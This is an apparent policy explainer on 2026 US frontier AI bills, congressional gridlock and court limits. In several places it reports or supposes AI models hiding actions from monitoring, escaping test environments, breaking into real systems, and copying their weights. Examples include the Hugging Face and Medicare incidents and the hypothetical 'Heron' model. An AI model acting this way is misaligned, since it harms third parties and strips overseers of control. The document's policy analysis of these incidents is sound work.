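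The June draft's list of reportable incidents left out cases where a model deceives its developers to escape monitoring, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. The July bill added these cases and narrowed "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident, so a model that helped with thousands of small frauds worth $2 billion in total would probably not count.

### Which developers FRONTIER covers

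The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Duties increase with the developer's size. Trahan's revision may change some of these details.

| Developer | Conditions, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a frontier model or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents |
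| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also undergo assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The two upper tiers apply only to developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on a model and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from the framework, audit and verifier requirements, unless an affiliated company had enough revenue to count. This gap is odd because a developer that keeps its best model for internal research may have little revenue but pose a great deal of risk. The official in charge, a new under secretary for AI security, may raise the thresholds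 but not lower them, so the bill could not easily cover developers who learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. This definition is much broader than the June executive order, which covers only hacking ability. Loss of control is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

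To meet the bill's safety standard, a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. A model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected loss is $20 billion. Most engineers would consider a 2% chance of disaster reckless in a bridge. The test also depends on the probability of disaster, which nobody can yet estimate well.

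Private companies called independent verification organizations would apply this test. To get a licence, a verifier would have to give the under secretary its proposed benchmarks and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The auditors under the White House accord have no comparable overseer.

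A developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could enforce this.

### How MONITOR and SAFE differ

MONITOR also uses independent verifiers, but it adds a full licensing regime for the release of advanced models. Under SAFE, the government would test models itself and set the safety standards they must meet. A coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for something similar in a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter called for binding standards written by the government rather than the companies.

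SAFE also has the clearest rule on liability. Developers would be responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Today the victim of an AI agent's break-in generally has to prove intent or carelessness. If victims would still have to prove carelessness under SAFE, the rule adds little to ordinary negligence law. Otherwise, a developer would have to pay for a break-in even after taking every reasonable precaution, which gives it a strong reason to keep a poorly understood model away from the internet.

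| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, in the July text | Advanced models; exact threshold not established | Frontier models; exact threshold not established |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | Models must meet government standards |
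| Who can block release | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Liability for harm | Not established | Not established | Developers answer for unintended acts against third parties |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, in the July text | Not established | Civil penalties; amounts not established |
| When it takes effect | Rules within 180 days, frameworks and audits after a year, in the July text | Not established | Emergency orders almost at once; most other parts after 18 months |

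Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but they see its 18-month wait as its biggest problem. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, most of its rules would start on January 1, 2029, after several new generations of models. FRONTIER sets a faster schedule, but the July text requires its rules to go through ordinary public comment, and even the fastest rule in GAO's 2009 sample took about twice as long as the bill allows.

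### Evaluators inside the companies

Government inspectors already work full time at American nuclear plants and at the largest banks. SAFE would similarly place evaluators at AI developers to test models before the companies use them internally and before they go on sale. In September, before introducing MONITOR, Schiff called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions and said the law should require them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

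An on-site evaluator can see things that a visiting tester can't, such as whether engineers ignored a warning from the monitoring system. Evaluators would also see a model earlier than under the voluntary framework, but the timing depends on what counts as internal use. If a developer's own tests don't count, evaluators might arrive only after the riskiest runs, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

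Resident inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect. The usual remedy is to rotate them every few years, which is hard when few people have the skills for the job.

### Limits on growth and on AI that builds AI

SAFE is the first federal bill to directly address the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. Companies would have to "specify" those bounds themselves, so the rule's strength would depend on whether CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose.

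A limit on inputs is easier to check. CAISI might limit a developer with 200,000 chips to using 30% of them, or 60,000, for research, leaving 140,000 to serve customers. Inspectors could verify that from computer logs. But researchers who found a better training method could still make a much more capable model on those 60,000 chips.

A limit on capabilities is closer to the danger but harder to apply. Suppose CAISI said that the length of software tasks a model can complete could at most double in six months. The developer would only learn that it had broken the limit after training the model. It would then need to restrict access to the model, and it would have an incentive to make its tests show a lower score.

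These limits respond to concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little human help. SAFE would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Defining "meaningful" would be the hard part. If AI agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day and five researchers divided the reviews among themselves, each researcher would have less than two and a half minutes per experiment in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to approve an experiment, but not to understand a new training method. A useful rule would have to limit the number of experiments per reviewer, or require closer review of the few that could produce a much stronger model.

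The other proposals are milder. Trahan's revised bill adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office says the act responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Tracking would not slow that development, but CAISI would need the measurements before it could set a sensible limit.

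### One model under three bills

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model called Heron in March 2030, using 4 × 10^26 operations. In tests, Heron gives an amateur detailed help with making a virus. It also hides some of its actions from the company's monitoring software while doing routine work for an engineer. The company believes its filters will block the dangerous biology answers and wants to launch in May.

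Under FRONTIER, the company would follow its own published framework to decide whether employees may use Heron. It would probably have to report the hidden actions, because they happened outside a test designed to provoke them. A licensed verifier examines the company's safeguards, finds that the filters fail too often, and recommends a repair, but the company disagrees. Since FRONTIER does not require approval, Heron goes on sale in May unless the Commerce Department stops it.

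Under MONITOR, the verifier's findings would affect whether the regulator approves Heron. If the regulator refused, the company could not release the model. But the approval requirement applies to release, so on its own it would not stop employees from using Heron.

Under SAFE, government evaluators test Heron in March, before employees start using it. Heron fails the biology standard. The company improves the filters, the evaluators get past them again, and the Commerce Secretary blocks the release. If the company had instead run Heron internally and one of its agents had broken into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue.

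FRONTIER and MONITOR differ most when officials do nothing. If the department is short of staff or can't decide, Heron reaches the public under FRONTIER but stays off the market under MONITOR. A company that believes its product is safe will therefore prefer FRONTIER, while people who fear a catastrophe will prefer MONITOR.

A $1 million daily penalty for a single reporting violation would be a minor expense for the company, which earns about $55 million a day. Penalties for several violations could add up, but an order to stop would matter much more.

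### Kill switches, a duty of care and Anthropic's draft

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to have the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill also provides for government shutdown orders and daily fines. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). His committee received the July version of FRONTIER.

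A draft bill from Senate negotiators, which Reuters reported in September, would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under a duty of care, a court would usually decide after an accident whether the company's precautions had been reasonable.

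This approach adapts well, because what counts as reasonable shifts as companies learn more. It also spares Congress from writing technical standards. But a court can do little about a disaster that has already happened, and the damages from a large one could exceed everything the developer owns. The power to block models partly makes up for this.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

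### Should developers need permission?

Critics of licensing worry that if one office has to approve every model, a shortage of testers will delay useful products or turn the review into a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about an OpenAI policy blueprint, warning that a release requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity.

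Supporters can point out that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so the office would review a few dozen models a year at most. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks of its limited preview. The office could probably keep up with major releases, but developers also change their products constantly, and approving every update would overwhelm almost any regulator. The July FRONTIER text would require a new risk assessment only after a "substantial modification", such as releasing a model's weights. A licensing law would need a similar rule.

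A licence also gives officials power to reward friends and punish critics, which is a serious objection given the accusations of favouritism after the June order against Anthropic. But Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing what the administration already does, so it should be compared with informal pressure under unpublished rules. A developer that is refused a licence is better off if there are written criteria it can challenge. If the criteria were as vague as "unsafe", though, a licensing law would mostly make the existing risk of favouritism permanent.

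### Can private verifiers be trusted?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The banks that sold the investments paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency. AI verifiers could be similarly tempted to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that written rules can't keep up with AI but that competing verifiers can, as long as they are "accountable for real-world outcomes" (Capitol Releases). The July bill's rules on conflicts of interest and licence revocation are meant to provide that accountability. Private firms can also pay enough to attract experts, which the government often can't.

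Revoking a verifier's licence works best against frequent, small failures. A verifier that approves ten leaky products will soon lose its licence, but one that is careless about a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe could stay in business for decades. Competition may not help much either, because with about five customers, losing one could cost a verifier a fifth of its income, giving it a strong reason to avoid displeasing any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. On the evidence so far, SAFE has the better design for the few largest developers, provided the government can hire the evaluators. FRONTIER's verifiers would make more sense if dozens of companies were building frontier models.

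### When should the government be able to shut a model down?

Read literally, a duty to be able to shut down any very powerful system would stop developers from releasing one as a free download, since they could not recall the copies. Defenders of open models see that as a serious drawback because researchers and small companies rely on these models. Supporters of the duty can reply that developers should not permanently release a model that could cause a catastrophe. That reply is convincing only for the most dangerous models, so the threshold for the duty would have to be high.

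Businesses also worry about losing a product they depend on, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Throttling reduces that problem. If a model's agents were breaking into other systems, the developer could disable the model's internet access but still let it answer questions for doctors and programmers. Developers would need to build and practise these partial controls in advance, which is a good argument for requiring the capability even if the government rarely uses it.

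The greater worry is that officials will act on weak evidence. SAFE's sponsors promise due process and say the emergency power is targeted at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The July FRONTIER text uses similar wording but defines it loosely. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model that might help someone make a weapon next year arguably poses a present risk today, so the word "imminent" would hardly restrain an official who wanted to act. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that serious harm is likely within a set period, such as 30 days.

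A tight limit would have a drawback too. A model that secretly copied its weights to outside computers might do no visible harm for months. By the time officials could show that a disaster was 30 days away, the developer would no longer be able to shut down every copy.

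## Why has Congress not passed a frontier AI safety law?

Congress can legislate on AI when it wants to. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House had passed it 409–2. No bill setting safety duties for frontier developers has come close to that level of support.

Eleven of the dozens of AI bills before Congress in 2026 cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House did pass a bill on September 16 that would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called an electricity measure of this kind "relatively toothless" and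 described it as the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections.

| Measure | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Became law in May 2025 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI rules | Passed the House in May 2025; the Senate removed it that July |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Data center electricity costs | Passed the House in September 2026 |
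| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI | No floor vote before the midterms |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026; no floor vote before the midterms |
| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | Published or introduced in December 2026 |

Some people who follow Congress blame the dispute over state law. Others blame the way Congress works, industry money, voters who care more about other issues, or a deliberate choice to wait. Each explanation implies something that should have happened in 2025 and 2026.

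### The dispute over state law

Developers that sell to the whole country would rather follow one federal rule than 50 state ones. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that a strict state can end up setting the rule for everyone, because a company can't practically train a different model for each state. Many Democrats and safety advocates would accept preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, only in return for strong federal rules, if at all.

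In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for states to receive broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban also voted to remove it. Cruz had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a shorter ban, but she withdrew from the deal the night before the vote.

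Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some of about $21 billion in broadband money from states that kept them. It also led the Justice Department to set up a task force in January to sue states. The order could not override a state law by itself, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *March 2026* (2026). When Baker Botts wrote, the task force had filed no suits, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department's list.

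States continued to pass their own AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, eight days after Trump's order. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California's law inspired both New York's and a later one in Illinois. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that by June 2026 states were regulating AI more than before.

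Preemption does not appear to be the main obstacle, because a bill without it has also failed to reach a vote. That bill, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is about testing models at the Energy Department, not about state law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE all leave stronger state laws in place, but they came too late in the session to show whether bills without preemption can advance.

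The history of FRONTIER suggests that preemption is one of the concessions needed for a deal. The preemption in earlier versions made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). When Trahan took it out, her Republican partner, Obernolte, did not formally sign on to the new text. Dropping preemption gains votes on one side but risks losing them on the other, which makes a bipartisan law harder to write. This doesn't explain why House leaders gave none of the bills a vote.

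### Committees, the filibuster and the calendar

FRONTIER would give power to the Commerce Department, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Energy Department, and the Lieu–Moran kill switch bill to Homeland Security. Different committees oversee those departments, and a bill normally starts in a committee, so a sponsor's choice of department also determines which chairmen have to agree. In the Senate, Cruz was working on a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, Maria Cantwell, was not part of those talks.

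Under the filibuster, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget bills are exempt, so supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws put it in one. But Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, so a requirement to test models would almost certainly not qualify.

The Senate can also pass a bill immediately if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this on September 16 with a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Semafor that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

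Congress was short of time. The House planned to leave in mid-September and return in early November. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until members had passed AI safeguards. A month earlier, The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) had attributed the slow progress to a large backlog of other bills.

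Frontier safety bills stalled in the House, where a simple majority is enough and the Speaker largely controls what comes to the floor. This suggests that the Senate filibuster was not the main cause. Speaker Johnson said in September that the industry's warnings were overstated and that companies "can self-regulate". Several senators told Roll Call that Senate Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week. The crowded calendar made delay easier, but leaders also chose not to use the time they had for frontier safety. Members got around the calendar for the chip measures by attaching them to the annual defence bill.

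Trump's opposition is another reason. In September he called the concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Few Republican leaders want to hold a difficult vote on a bill their own president will reject. The veto threat is a good explanation for 2026, but Congress did not pass a frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024 either, when Biden, who had ordered developers to report on safety, would probably have signed one. An earlier version of the Thune–Klobuchar bill cleared committee in that Congress and went no further.

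### Campaign money

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from Anthropic, which funds candidates who favor regulation, so not all of it went to opponents of regulation.

*The AI factions* (Gage 2026) reports spending on races by super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. By November 6, those opposed to heavy AI regulation had spent $27.9 million and those in favor of stronger rules had spent $44.4 million.

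| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law that overrides state laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
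| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a political liability | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Leading the Future's backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the industry's groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Their largest general election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline." Public First described the results as "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,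 2026).

The results are weaker evidence of AI money's influence than Public First suggests. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won. The 11-for-11 record reported for the two groups in the last row also counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Of the ten people they targeted, only Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost a seat in a way that a Democratic wave can't explain.

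Fear of industry spending could have deterred Congress from acting, even though the industry was ultimately outspent. A member who fears a $5 million advertising campaign may avoid sponsoring a bill, even if the campaign never runs. This influence is hard to measure because it leaves no record. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and says it is preparing for 2028.

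The timing suggests, however, that money was not the main cause. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after Congress had already discussed frontier AI for more than two years without passing a law. Lobbying began earlier, and the Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's donations to Trump's 2025 inauguration bought it influence over policy. But Trump's 2024 campaign platform opposed AI regulation and promised to repeal Biden's order, so the donations may have strengthened a position he already held.

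### What voters want, and how much

Broad public support has not been enough to get a frontier AI safety law through Congress. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

Members of Congress care about whether an issue will affect how people vote. Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure is probably too high as a measure of concern about frontier safety, because the question combined AI with data centers and voters who are asked directly about an issue tend to say it mattered.

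Data centers have a much more immediate effect on voters. They can raise electricity bills, use water and make noise. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. In November, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Anger over data centers also helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

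Journalists disagree about how much AI influenced the national result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI for the Democratic wins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits better with the size of the Democratic victory, which reached states and districts where AI was hardly an issue.

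This explanation fits Congress's record well. If members respond to the harms voters notice, they should act on electricity costs before loss of control of AI, and the one AI-related bill the House passed in September was about electricity costs. The explanation also accounts for the Take It Down Act, since voters can easily picture a teenager whose classmates spread a fake nude photograph of her or him. A model that hides its actions from its developer's monitoring software has no victim yet, and few voters would know whether their representative had done anything about it.

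### The case for waiting

Some people think Congress has been right to hold back. ICLE, which recommends "strategic forbearance", argues that nobody yet knows how AI will develop, that existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products already cover most harms, and that rules written too early tend to outlast the reasons for them. It gives the example of American telecommunications regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, which it says delayed digital networks and mobile phones.

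Economists call the benefit of waiting for better information "option value". Suppose a safety rule would cost companies an unrecoverable $4 billion and has an even chance of preventing either $10 billion of harm or none. If Congress acts now, the expected gain is $5 billion minus $4 billion, or $1 billion. If Congress could learn within a year whether the rule works, it would adopt the rule only if it does. It would then have an even chance of gaining $6 billion, for an expected gain of $3 billion, minus the harm the rule would have been expected to prevent during that year. Waiting is therefore better if that harm is below $2 billion.

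The calculation favors waiting a year only if the year brings useful information and the harm in the meantime stays limited. ICLE's main precedent, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, shows how a legislature can keep gathering information while it delays regulation. The Act barred most safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft for a fixed period, but the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed every launch, investigated accidents and could make rules after a serious incident. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing.

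No federal law requires frontier AI developers to report serious incidents or lets an agency routinely investigate them. By ICLE's own standard, Congress has been waiting without doing much to learn. California's law comes closer to that standard because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design and train models, but doing so could remove one of the few sources of the information its argument depends on.

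The space law also shows that a delay in regulating can become as hard to undo as a bad rule. The ban on safety rules was originally due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times, including a year after a 2014 test flight crash killed a pilot, and it now runs to 2028. AI also differs from spaceflight in who bears the danger, because space passengers accept the risk in writing, while the companies that AI models broke into in 2026 had not agreed to any risk.

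The concern about small firms is sound in general. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.01% at one with $20 billion. This is a good argument against broad laws such as Colorado's, which covers many ordinary uses of AI, but a weak one against FRONTIER, because the heavier duties in its July text apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

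Few members of Congress have made the case for restraint as carefully as ICLE does. Tillis came fairly close in September, when he proposed that companies first work out how to regulate themselves and that Congress then write some of the results into law. Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because of China, but most of the frontier bills would not impose one. Some people in Washington have thought through their support for restraint, but Congress as a whole seems to have held back more because no one plan has a majority.

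### Did the 2026 break-ins change anything?

Companies disclosed a series of incidents between July and October 2026 that safety advocates had long predicted:

- In July, OpenAI said two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.
- Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.
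- In August, Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google followed in September.
- Also in September, Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
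- On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US agencies.
- By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

For a few days in September, Congress looked as if it might respond. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Five days later, Thune, who was working on a bill with Klobuchar, said only "we'll see" about whether it would gain support. Kennedy had a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley was promoting a safety bill, but senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*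 (Stanciuc, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that more members were willing to regulate AI than before, though a law might not come quickly.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. The White House accord, the FTC's investigation and the SI Force were all public by early October, which may have eased some of the pressure on Congress to pass a law. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that a law should "put a little more process around it".

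Sponsors wrote such incidents into their bills, but no bill passed, so the simple theory that a crisis produces a law did not hold in this case.

The 2026 break-ins were a mild crisis. Nobody is known to have died in them, and most people never noticed them. They were more like near misses in aviation, which teach engineers a great deal but rarely lead legislators to act. By contrast, in 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year, after earlier versions had been stuck for about five years. A disaster with many victims might still produce an AI safety law within months, and members would probably turn to whichever bill was ready.

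### What the Democratic majorities can change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim estimated they would win 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House.

A Democratic House majority can choose committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, which removes the obstacle that stopped the frontier AI bills in the House. It can also issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature. A committee could demand the unpublished testing framework or the evidence behind the June export order against Anthropic. The administration might resist, and a court fight could last for months.

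Passing a law is harder because, with 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. They could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding his veto would require two-thirds of both chambers. By Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to reach that threshold if every member voted and no Democrat defected.

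Keeping every Democrat may be difficult too. The party won with many different kinds of candidates and little agreement about AI. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect it to fracture. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said the country may need a moratorium on data centers if Congress doesn't rein them in, while Trahan's priority is frontier safety. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Voters angry about data centers may expect the party to deal with those first.

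Forecasts of what will pass depend mostly on Trump. Hashim suspects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will enact a law stronger than the July FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the election defeat could make Trump more willing to sign such a law and Republicans more willing to defy him. But Londono (2026) concludes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that only a light-touch bill would survive a veto. Trump was still calling the issue a hoax in a September post, which supports Londono's view. Within three weeks, however, he had signed the accord with the companies and created a task force, so his position on safety is less fixed than his posts suggest.

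Democrats could also attach safety rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence authorization. He would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies, and Congress overrode him nine days later with votes from both parties.

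## What would the courts allow?

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, officials must rely on older statutes, and judges decide what those statutes allow. The Supreme Court has recently made it harder for officials to claim a large new power under an old law. A new law would remove that obstacle, but the Constitution would still limit how Congress could restrict the release of models, demand reports from developers or take a product off the market.

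### Big decisions need clear permission

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency took this to mean cleaner operation at each plant. In 2015 it used the same phrase to justify a plan to cut coal's share of the country's electricity generation from 38% to 27% by 2030. Six Supreme Court justices rejected this in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). They said EPA needed "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of such economic and political importance, and that the vague word "system" did not provide it.

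Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. The justices distrusted EPA's claim partly because the agency had found the power in a rarely used section of an old law and had no traditional expertise in running the electricity grid. Congress had also repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs. An agency that claimed general power to approve AI models would face much the same objections, although Congress has mostly left AI licensing bills without a vote, which is weaker evidence against the agency than voting them down would be. A demand for reports from a few developers would be easier to defend, because it would burden them little and leave them free to sell their products.

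### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. In 2025 Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine and said it has no exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give the president wide discretion.

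Law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine now looks weaker, since Justice Barrett treats it as little more than ordinary statutory interpretation. That may not help the government much on AI, because a president who relies on a statute that doesn't mention approving models could lose under either the doctrine or ordinary interpretation, as Trump did on tariffs.

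The ruling leaves most other uses of IEEPA alone. The majority declined to define the president's remaining power over imports, but it gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the law allows. A president who forbade an American company to sell a model to buyers in Russia would therefore have a stronger legal case than one who taxed the sale, though the ban would still have to fall outside IEEPA's exception for informational materials.

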